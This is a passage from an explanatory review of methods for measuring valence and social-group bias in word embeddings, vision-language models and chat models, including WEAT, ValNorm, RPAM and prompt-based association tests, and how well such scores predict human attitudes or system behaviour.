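Valence can still be measured, because ValNorm scores of up to 0.88 show that embeddings separate strongly pleasant from strongly unpleasant words despite their shared contexts. The standard lists help because they consist mostly of concrete words like "rainbow" and "vomit", which have less in common than "good" and "bad". Similar contexts mainly make the score more vulnerable to other distortions, such as frequency, and don't favour any group by themselves.

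### Neutral words in unpleasant company

Linguists use the term semantic prosody for the positive or negative associations a word acquires from the words around it. "Cause" is the standard example. People rate it at 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 9, almost exactly neutral, but the nouns that most often follow it include "death", "problems", "damage" and "pain".

Hauser and Schwarz chose four verbs that tend to appear with unpleasant words ("cause", "commit", "ease" and "peddle") and four that tend to appear with pleasant ones ("gain", "guarantee", "restore" and "provide"). They scored them in word2vec with the usual 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant seed words. The first group had an effect size of −0.31 and the second 0.51, while 1,000 random words averaged 0.01. "Cause" scored −1.05, so the other three verbs in its group must be much closer to neutral.

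A word can therefore be clearly unpleasant in an embedding even if people don't rate it as unpleasant. ValNorm would rarely reveal this, because it mostly uses words with extreme ratings, for which text and human judgment agree. The same mismatch could occur with the name of a group.

Hauser and Schwarz then tested whether the words that usually appear with these verbs affect people's judgements. In a task like Fazio's, they briefly showed a verb before each noun or picture to be judged. Verbs that usually appear with unpleasant words made people faster at recognising negative items, and verbs that usually appear with pleasant words did the same for positive ones. Other verbs with the same ratings but no such pattern had no similar effect. This comparison matters because the two main groups weren't perfectly equal in rated valence. The groups differed by about 1.3 standard deviations, which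 was not significant with four verbs in each.

Frequent mention alongside unpleasant words may harm a group even if every article is sympathetic. Readers who keep seeing the group's name next to "poverty" and "assault" may come to react negatively to the name itself, even if they would reject the association when asked.

### What reasoning changes in language models

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) used the same eight verbs to study chat models. Many of these models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning. The researchers wanted to know whether reasoning weakens word associations in general or only those about social groups.

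In their task, the model receives a shuffled list of words from two categories, such as career and family, and assigns each word to one of two targets, such as "Ben" or "Julia". The score is

score = share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

A score of 1 means every answer follows the stereotype, 0 means no lean, and −1 means every answer goes against it. Apsel and Jones ran 15 such tests on race, gender, religion and health, 50 times each, with and without reasoning.

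| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude comparison provides the clearest evidence, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The GPT row compares two models that may also differ in ways other than reasoning. Averaged over all the models, reasoning had the least effect on the tests of skin tone and weight. Apsel and Jones suggest this is because "dark", "light", "fat" and "thin" have common meanings unrelated to people.

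In the second experiment, the models matched pleasant and unpleasant words with the eight verbs. Without reasoning, they tended to match unpleasant words with "cause" and the other verbs in its group, as the words that usually accompany these verbs would suggest. Reasoning made no significant difference. If the answers varied by similar amounts with and without reasoning, the published statistics imply that reasoning reduced the association by at most about a quarter. The scores of the GPT and Claude models rose slightly with reasoning.

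Apsel and Jones argue that reasoning brings in values from the companies' safety training, which covers prejudice but not verbs. This fits the results, though they didn't examine the reasoning text to confirm it. If they are right, the lower scores on the social tests show only that the models avoid stereotyped answers when they reason. A model could still represent a group's name as unpleasant without this task detecting it.

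The argument assumes that the models consider the verbs neutral when asked directly, and Apsel and Jones report no significant difference between the two groups of verbs in any model's ratings. For Claude, however, the published t-value of 2.78 with six degrees of freedom corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, not the 0.07 in the paper. Claude may therefore have rated the "restore" group as more pleasant from the start, in which case we wouldn't expect reasoning to remove the association.

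### Checks for a careful study

Most of these explanations are testable when researchers have the training text or can train their own embeddings:

1. Count every name, label and seed word in the text. Swap words until the two groups are about equally common, and do the same for the two seed lists.
2. Repeat the test with random neutral words that have the same frequencies as the names. If these words often produce an effect as large as the one for the groups, frequency is enough to explain it. The usual permutation test can't show this.
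3. Train an embedding on a shuffled copy of the text. Any consistent difference between the groups that remains is an artefact.
4. Compare the result with a measure based on direct counts.

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, describe a suitable measure for the last check. Adapted to valence, it is

bias = log [P(name | pleasant) / P(name | unpleasant)]

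where P(name | pleasant) is the probability of finding the name close to a pleasant seed word. If the name makes up 3 in 100,000 of the words near pleasant seeds and 2 in 100,000 of those near unpleasant seeds, the bias is log 1.5, or about 0.41. If the name becomes half as common but keeps the same company, both shares halve and the result stays the same. In shuffled text, the gender version of this measure showed no clear dependence on frequency, though it leaned slightly toward men throughout. Its weaknesses are that it is noisy for rare words and misses indirect associations, such as a link through synonyms.

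The training text of commercial models is usually secret, but researchers can still use several labels for each group, try other seed lists, leave out one seed word at a time, and separate words of misfortune from words of condemnation. They should choose the lists before they see any results for groups, and report all the results, not just the average. Scores for "orphans" and "cause" would show how unpleasant a word can score when nobody condemns what it stands for.

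The most direct check is to read 200 random passages in which the group's name occurs near an unpleasant seed word. Researchers can record whether the writer of each passage condemns the group, describes harm done to it, or is writing about something else. An estimated share of 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

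## Do valence scores predict human attitudes or system behaviour?

A high ValNorm score shows that an embedding orders words like "rainbow" and "vomit" by pleasantness much as people do. Researchers who score a social group usually also want the score to match how people feel about the group, or to indicate how software built on the embedding will treat that group.

### Predicting the results of 95 attitude tests

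In *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022) reviewed earlier studies and concluded that embeddings give valid and reliable estimates of bias. In *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, Bhatia and Walasek (2023) measured how valid such estimates are, using about 200,000 responses to 95 IATs from Project Implicit, which runs the tests online. Each IAT compares attitudes toward two things, such as dogs and cats, gay and straight people, or astrology and science.

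For each IAT, Bhatia and Walasek averaged the participants' scores and tried to predict the average from word2vec vectors. One method was WEAT with the original seed words, but without dividing by the standard deviation, because that would have made different tests hard to compare. The other, the Valence Estimation Model (VEM), is a regression trained to predict Warriner and colleagues' valence ratings from word vectors. If it predicts a rating of 6.5 for dogs and 6.0 for cats, the predicted attitude is 0.5 in favour of dogs.

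WEAT explained 13% of the variance in the average IAT scores. VEM explained 26%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.51 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.65). Predicting the scores from VEM instead of guessing the overall average for every test reduces the typical error by only about 14%, since √(1 − 0.26) is 0.86.

That is far below the ValNorm scores of up to 0.88, partly because an IAT often compares two targets with similar valence, such as friends and family, which are both pleasant, or capital punishment and imprisonment, which are both unpleasant. Across the tests, VEM's predictions for the two targets correlated at 0.53. If the predictions vary equally for both targets, their differences have about half the variance they would have if the targets were paired at random, and small differences are harder to predict.

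The choice of words also affected VEM's predictions. VEM explained 55% of the variance for IATs that had shown participants words, but only 12% for those that had shown pictures, for which Bhatia and Walasek had to choose a phrase for each target. The model wrongly predicted a preference for Pepsi over Coke, probably because "coke" also refers to a drug and a fuel. When participants supplied words for the pictures, the variance explained across all the IATs rose from 26% to 32%. Some of the unexplained variance therefore comes from poorly chosen words rather than from a difference between language and attitudes.

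VEM was worse at predicting what people said about their attitudes. Only three of 11 self-report measures were significantly related to it after correction for multiple tests. It best predicted people's beliefs about how their culture views the two things, explaining 13% of the variance.

Bhatia and Walasek say that language predicts IAT results better than any single self-report measure does, but VEM explained about 26% of the variance and the best self-report measure, stated preference, explained 24%, so the two are practically tied. Together they explained 41%, compared with the 50% they would have explained if they had not overlapped at all, so word vectors mostly add information that stated preferences lack.

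These are averages over many people, so they don't show that an embedding can predict one person's attitude. *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* describes the relationship between attitudes and behaviour as usually modest for individuals and considerably larger for geographic areas. Regional embedding scores need particular care, though, because name frequency could explain the results of van Loon and colleagues.

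Historical embeddings are even harder to check against human attitudes. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* cites research that traced stereotypes in English over 200 years. Attitude tests did not exist at the start of that period, so researchers can compare only the most recent decades with measured attitudes.

### The same task for people and chat models

*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* compares people with the chat models Mistral, Llama3 and Haiku. People had given the first three words that came to mind for each of about 12,000 cue words, with 100 repetitions per cue. The models did the same task. The researchers turned each set of answers into a network in which words that prompted each other more often had stronger links.

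One method measures a group's valence by activating a word such as "muslim" and letting the activation spread to linked words. At each step, every active word keeps half of its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours in proportion to the strength of the links. The group counts as pleasant if the activation ends up mainly on words with high valence ratings in the NRC VAD lexicon.

In the human network, "buddhist" and "christian" were relatively pleasant and "muslim" was relatively unpleasant. In all three models, "muslim" was more pleasant than in the human network, and "buddhist" was less pleasant. "African" was unpleasant in every network. Pleasantness differed between sexual orientations in all three models, but there was almost no difference in the human network. Llama3 represented gay and lesbian people as more pleasant than bisexual people.

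The researchers suggest that developers may have trained the models to correct certain biases and overshot. The study can't test this because it doesn't include versions of the models from before any such training. The results for sexual orientation may also reflect the other meanings of "straight". But the results for religion are a good reason to measure each model separately, even when it was trained on text that people wrote.

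### Why fine-tuning can break the link

Computer scientists call a bias intrinsic when they measure it in a model's vectors or probabilities, and extrinsic when they measure it in how the model performs a task. The first studies to compare the two found little relation between them. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues titled their 2021 paper *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*.

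*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) summarises three later studies. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) found only a weak correlation between the two kinds of measure in language models. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found that reducing intrinsic bias before fine-tuning did little to prevent discriminatory results afterwards. Cabello and colleagues (2023) found no consistent correlation in models that process both images and text.

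Fine-tuning means training a general model further on examples of one task, such as sorting comments into toxic and acceptable ones. A simple classifier gives each vector w a score of c · w, and the training examples determine c. The difference between two groups is then

difference in output = c · (w₁ − w₂)

A valence score, v · (w₁ − w₂), measures how much the vectors for two groups differ along the valence direction v. Suppose they differ by 0.1 along this direction and by 0.3 along a direction for formal language. A classifier that uses only valence will show a gap of 0.1, while one that uses only formality will show a gap of 0.3, even if valence is removed from the vectors beforehand. If people labelled the training examples in a biased way, the classifier can also learn to use whatever distinguishes the groups, so a gap can appear even when their valence is equal.

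### Image search with the same vectors

Ghate, who also led the study of 131 CLIP models, and his co-authors avoided this problem by leaving out fine-tuning. They used two versions of CLIP and a related model, BLIP-2, to search for the texts closest to a picture or the pictures closest to a text. One test of valence worked as follows:

1. Take 1,000 pictures of faces for each of six groups: Asian, Black and White men and women. The researchers made these by blending photographs of people from the same group.
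2. Calculate each face's SC-EAT score, using the 25 most pleasant and 25 most unpleasant words in the NRC VAD lexicon, in sentences like "This is the word happy."
3. Find the 500 sentences closest to the face among 20,000 such sentences, and average the human valence ratings of their words.
4. Within each group, correlate the faces' scores with these averages.

With other materials and the reverse direction of search, this gave 114 rank correlations, with an average of 0.83.

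| What the score measures | Picture to text | Text to picture |
|---|---|---|
| Valence of ordinary pictures or words | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Valence of faces or group labels | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Which group a face or label belongs to | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| How closely ordinary pictures or words match a group | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Only 42 of the 114 correlations, those in the first two rows, relate a valence score to the valence of the search results. The other 72 concern how closely an item matches one of the six groups.

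A positive correlation is almost unavoidable in this design because the score and the search use the same face vector and sentence vectors, and both measure closeness by cosine similarity. A face closer to pleasant sentences than to unpleasant ones gets a high score, and the search returns the sentences closest to that face. The 20,000 sentences searched include the 50 seed sentences, although these can make up at most a tenth of the results. When the search uses text to find ordinary photographs, it returns 500 of only 900.

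Ghate and colleagues argue that the result is not trivial because the correlation differs between groups. They are right that the geometry doesn't fix the correlation's exact size, since search results also depend on properties of a face other than pleasantness. But the correlations in the third row of the table, which doesn't involve valence, are about as high. The average of 0.83 therefore seems to reflect how well comparisons with a limited set of items predict a cosine search in general, and we can learn little from it about valence in particular.

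This is still useful to anyone who runs this kind of search engine, because a quick score can predict which pictures will return unpleasant text. But it is weak evidence about systems that use the vectors in other ways.

The correlations also compare faces only within a group. A Black woman's face with a low score tends to return less pleasant sentences than another Black woman's face with a higher score. If every Black woman's face returned sentences 0.1 more pleasant, the correlation would stay the same, but the gap between Black women and other groups in the search results would change. The study reports large gaps between groups in the scores themselves, with Black women lowest and Asian women highest. To show that these gaps carry over to the search results, one would have to compare them with gaps in the valence of the returned sentences.

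The scores predicted the search results less well for some groups. In BLIP-2, the correlation between the valence of group labels and the valence of the photographs they returned was 0.86 for White women, 0.53 for Black men and 0.51 for Asian men. The researchers attribute the low figures to under-representation in the training data. But when they tested whether labels returned faces of the right group, the correlation was 0.86 for Black women and only 0.53 for White women. They attribute this to the habit of mentioning race for Black women but not for White women.

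Both explanations are plausible, but the supporting word counts come from Google's collection of books, not from the models' training data. A low correlation for a group also means only that the score predicts that group's results less well, not that the results are worse.

### RPAM and the words a model writes

The Relative Probability Association Metric, from Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, uses a language model's predictions instead of its vectors. The researchers put a target word into a short prompt about associated words and record the model's raw score z for each seed word as the next word. They then convert the scores into shares:

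share of seed word a = exp(z for a) / sum of exp(z) over all the seed words

If a target's raw scores are 3 and 2 for two pleasant words and 1 for each of two unpleasant words, the shares are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The pleasant words then average 0.42 and the unpleasant ones 0.08. The target's valence is the difference between these averages, about 0.33, divided by the standard deviation of the shares, as in SC-WEAT.

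Converting raw probabilities to shares matters because some words are likely to come next whatever the target is. With raw probabilities, GPT-2's scores correlated with the ratings from Bellezza and colleagues at −0.37 for one prompt and 0.02 for another. With shares, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.85.

Hodel and colleagues describe this as better than the previous best, which they give as 0.76. That is VAST's result for the top layer, but VAST reached 0.87 in layer 8 with neutral sentences. Hodel and colleagues also chose their prompts by testing variations on GPT-2 with human valence ratings and the WEAT word lists, so the GPT-2 results are probably somewhat too high. For two versions of Mistral-7B, which they did not use to choose the prompts, the rank correlation with the human ratings was about 0.7.

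To test whether RPAM scores predict behaviour, researchers asked the chat version of Mistral to rate the same words from 1 to 5, with instructions adapted from the 1986 study. The model's ratings correlated at 0.73 with the RPAM scores and at 0.89 with the human ratings from 1986. The human ratings therefore predicted the model's answers better, and using them does not require examining the model.

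RPAM may still add something about this particular model. If we take 0.70 as the correlation between RPAM and the human ratings, the partial correlation between RPAM and the model's answers, controlling for the human ratings, is

(0.73 − 0.89 × 0.70) / √[(1 − 0.89²) × (1 − 0.70²)] ≈ 0.33

This remainder matters most for bias tests, because a model can be worth testing precisely where it differs from ordinary human ratings.

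In two further tests, models classified phrases from film reviews as positive or negative. On a measure where random guessing gives 0.5, the agreement between RPAM and the classifications was 0.74 for the base version of Mistral and 0.92 for a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the same collection of reviews. The second result doesn't contradict the earlier studies of fine-tuning, because Hodel and colleagues calculated the RPAM scores after fine-tuning, not before.

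All three tests of behaviour use mostly non-social words or film reviews. RPAM also reproduced the direction of all ten standard WEATs, including those on race and gender, but the study did not check whether these scores predict how a model treats people.

### Association tests by prompting

Developers of many commercial models don't give researchers access to vectors or probabilities, so Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, used only the models' written answers. They used the same word-sorting task as Apsel and Jones and scored the answers from −1 to 1, where 1 is fully stereotyped.

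Researchers first gave GPT-4 established tests of explicit bias, and it did well. For example, it chose "not enough info" for 98% of the questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. But when asked to sort 16 words between "black" and "white", it gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". Across eight models from 2023 and 2024, they found similar associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

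The result depends heavily on how the prompt names the group. In the supplement, Bai and colleagues report an average score of 0.998 for GPT-4 with the words "black" and "white", but −0.003 with family names. Neither score reliably measures racial bias in GPT-4. The family names include Johnson for Black people and Miller for White people, which hardly identify anyone's race, and the word "black" has unpleasant uses that have nothing to do with people.

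The researchers also gave the models decisions to make. In one task, the model wrote profiles of a Black and a White preschooler in a drawing competition, then suggested which child should draw "painful" and which "joyful". For GPT-4, each 1-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. At that rate, a 50% chance of such a decision at a score of 0 would become 73% at a score of 1.

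For this analysis, GPT-4 did the association test and then the decision task in the same prompt. A model that has just written "painful" next to "black" may then make a decision consistent with that pairing, particularly when the decision uses the same kind of words. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their decisions mirror the association test. Running the two tasks in separate conversations, and using decisions without the test's words, would show how well the test still predicts decisions.

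Scores from embeddings predicted the decisions less well than the sorting task did. GPT-4's own vectors were not available, so the embeddings came from two separate OpenAI models, and this is not a fair test of whether a model's vectors predict its behaviour. The sorting task was also the better predictor in Llama 3, whose vectors the researchers could access.

The form of the decision also matters. GPT-4 showed less bias when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no than when it had to divide two roles between two people. Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Ask Me Again Differently*, asked five models that answer questions about pictures whether a person was, for example, "brave" or "vulgar". They worded each question in five ways that meant nearly the same thing, and the probability of a "yes" changed significantly with the wording. A valence score could therefore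 predict the answers to one version of a question but not another.

### Where scores carry over, and what they miss

Valence scores have predicted system behaviour most clearly when researchers measured the same version of the model that performed the task, the task depended on pleasantness, and the task used words or pictures similar to those in the measurement. Rating words, judging film reviews and searching by cosine similarity all meet these conditions. Screening job applications may not, because a fine-tuned screening system could rely on properties of the text that have little to do with valence. A developer who wants to use a valence score as a warning sign should calculate it after the last stage of training and check it against decisions the product will make.

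Instructions can also change how valence scores relate to a model's answers. The self-reflection prompts that Zhang and colleagues tested altered both the scores and the answers, so a score measured on a phrase alone may not apply to a product that adds its own instructions to every request.

Some harms would not appear in a valence score even under ideal conditions. Malik and colleagues cite an audit in which CLIP misclassified 14% of pictures of Black people and less than 8% of pictures of other racial groups. Suppose two groups' faces have the same average valence, but one group's vectors lie closer together because the training data included few examples of that group. A system that identifies people by their faces will confuse members of that group with one another more often, although a valence test would find no difference between the groups.

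A group can also be missing or nearly missing from the results. If a search for "doctor" returns 100 pictures and only one shows a Black woman, she may look as pleasant as everyone else. Counting the people from each group would reveal the problem, just as counting errors for each group would reveal unequal accuracy.
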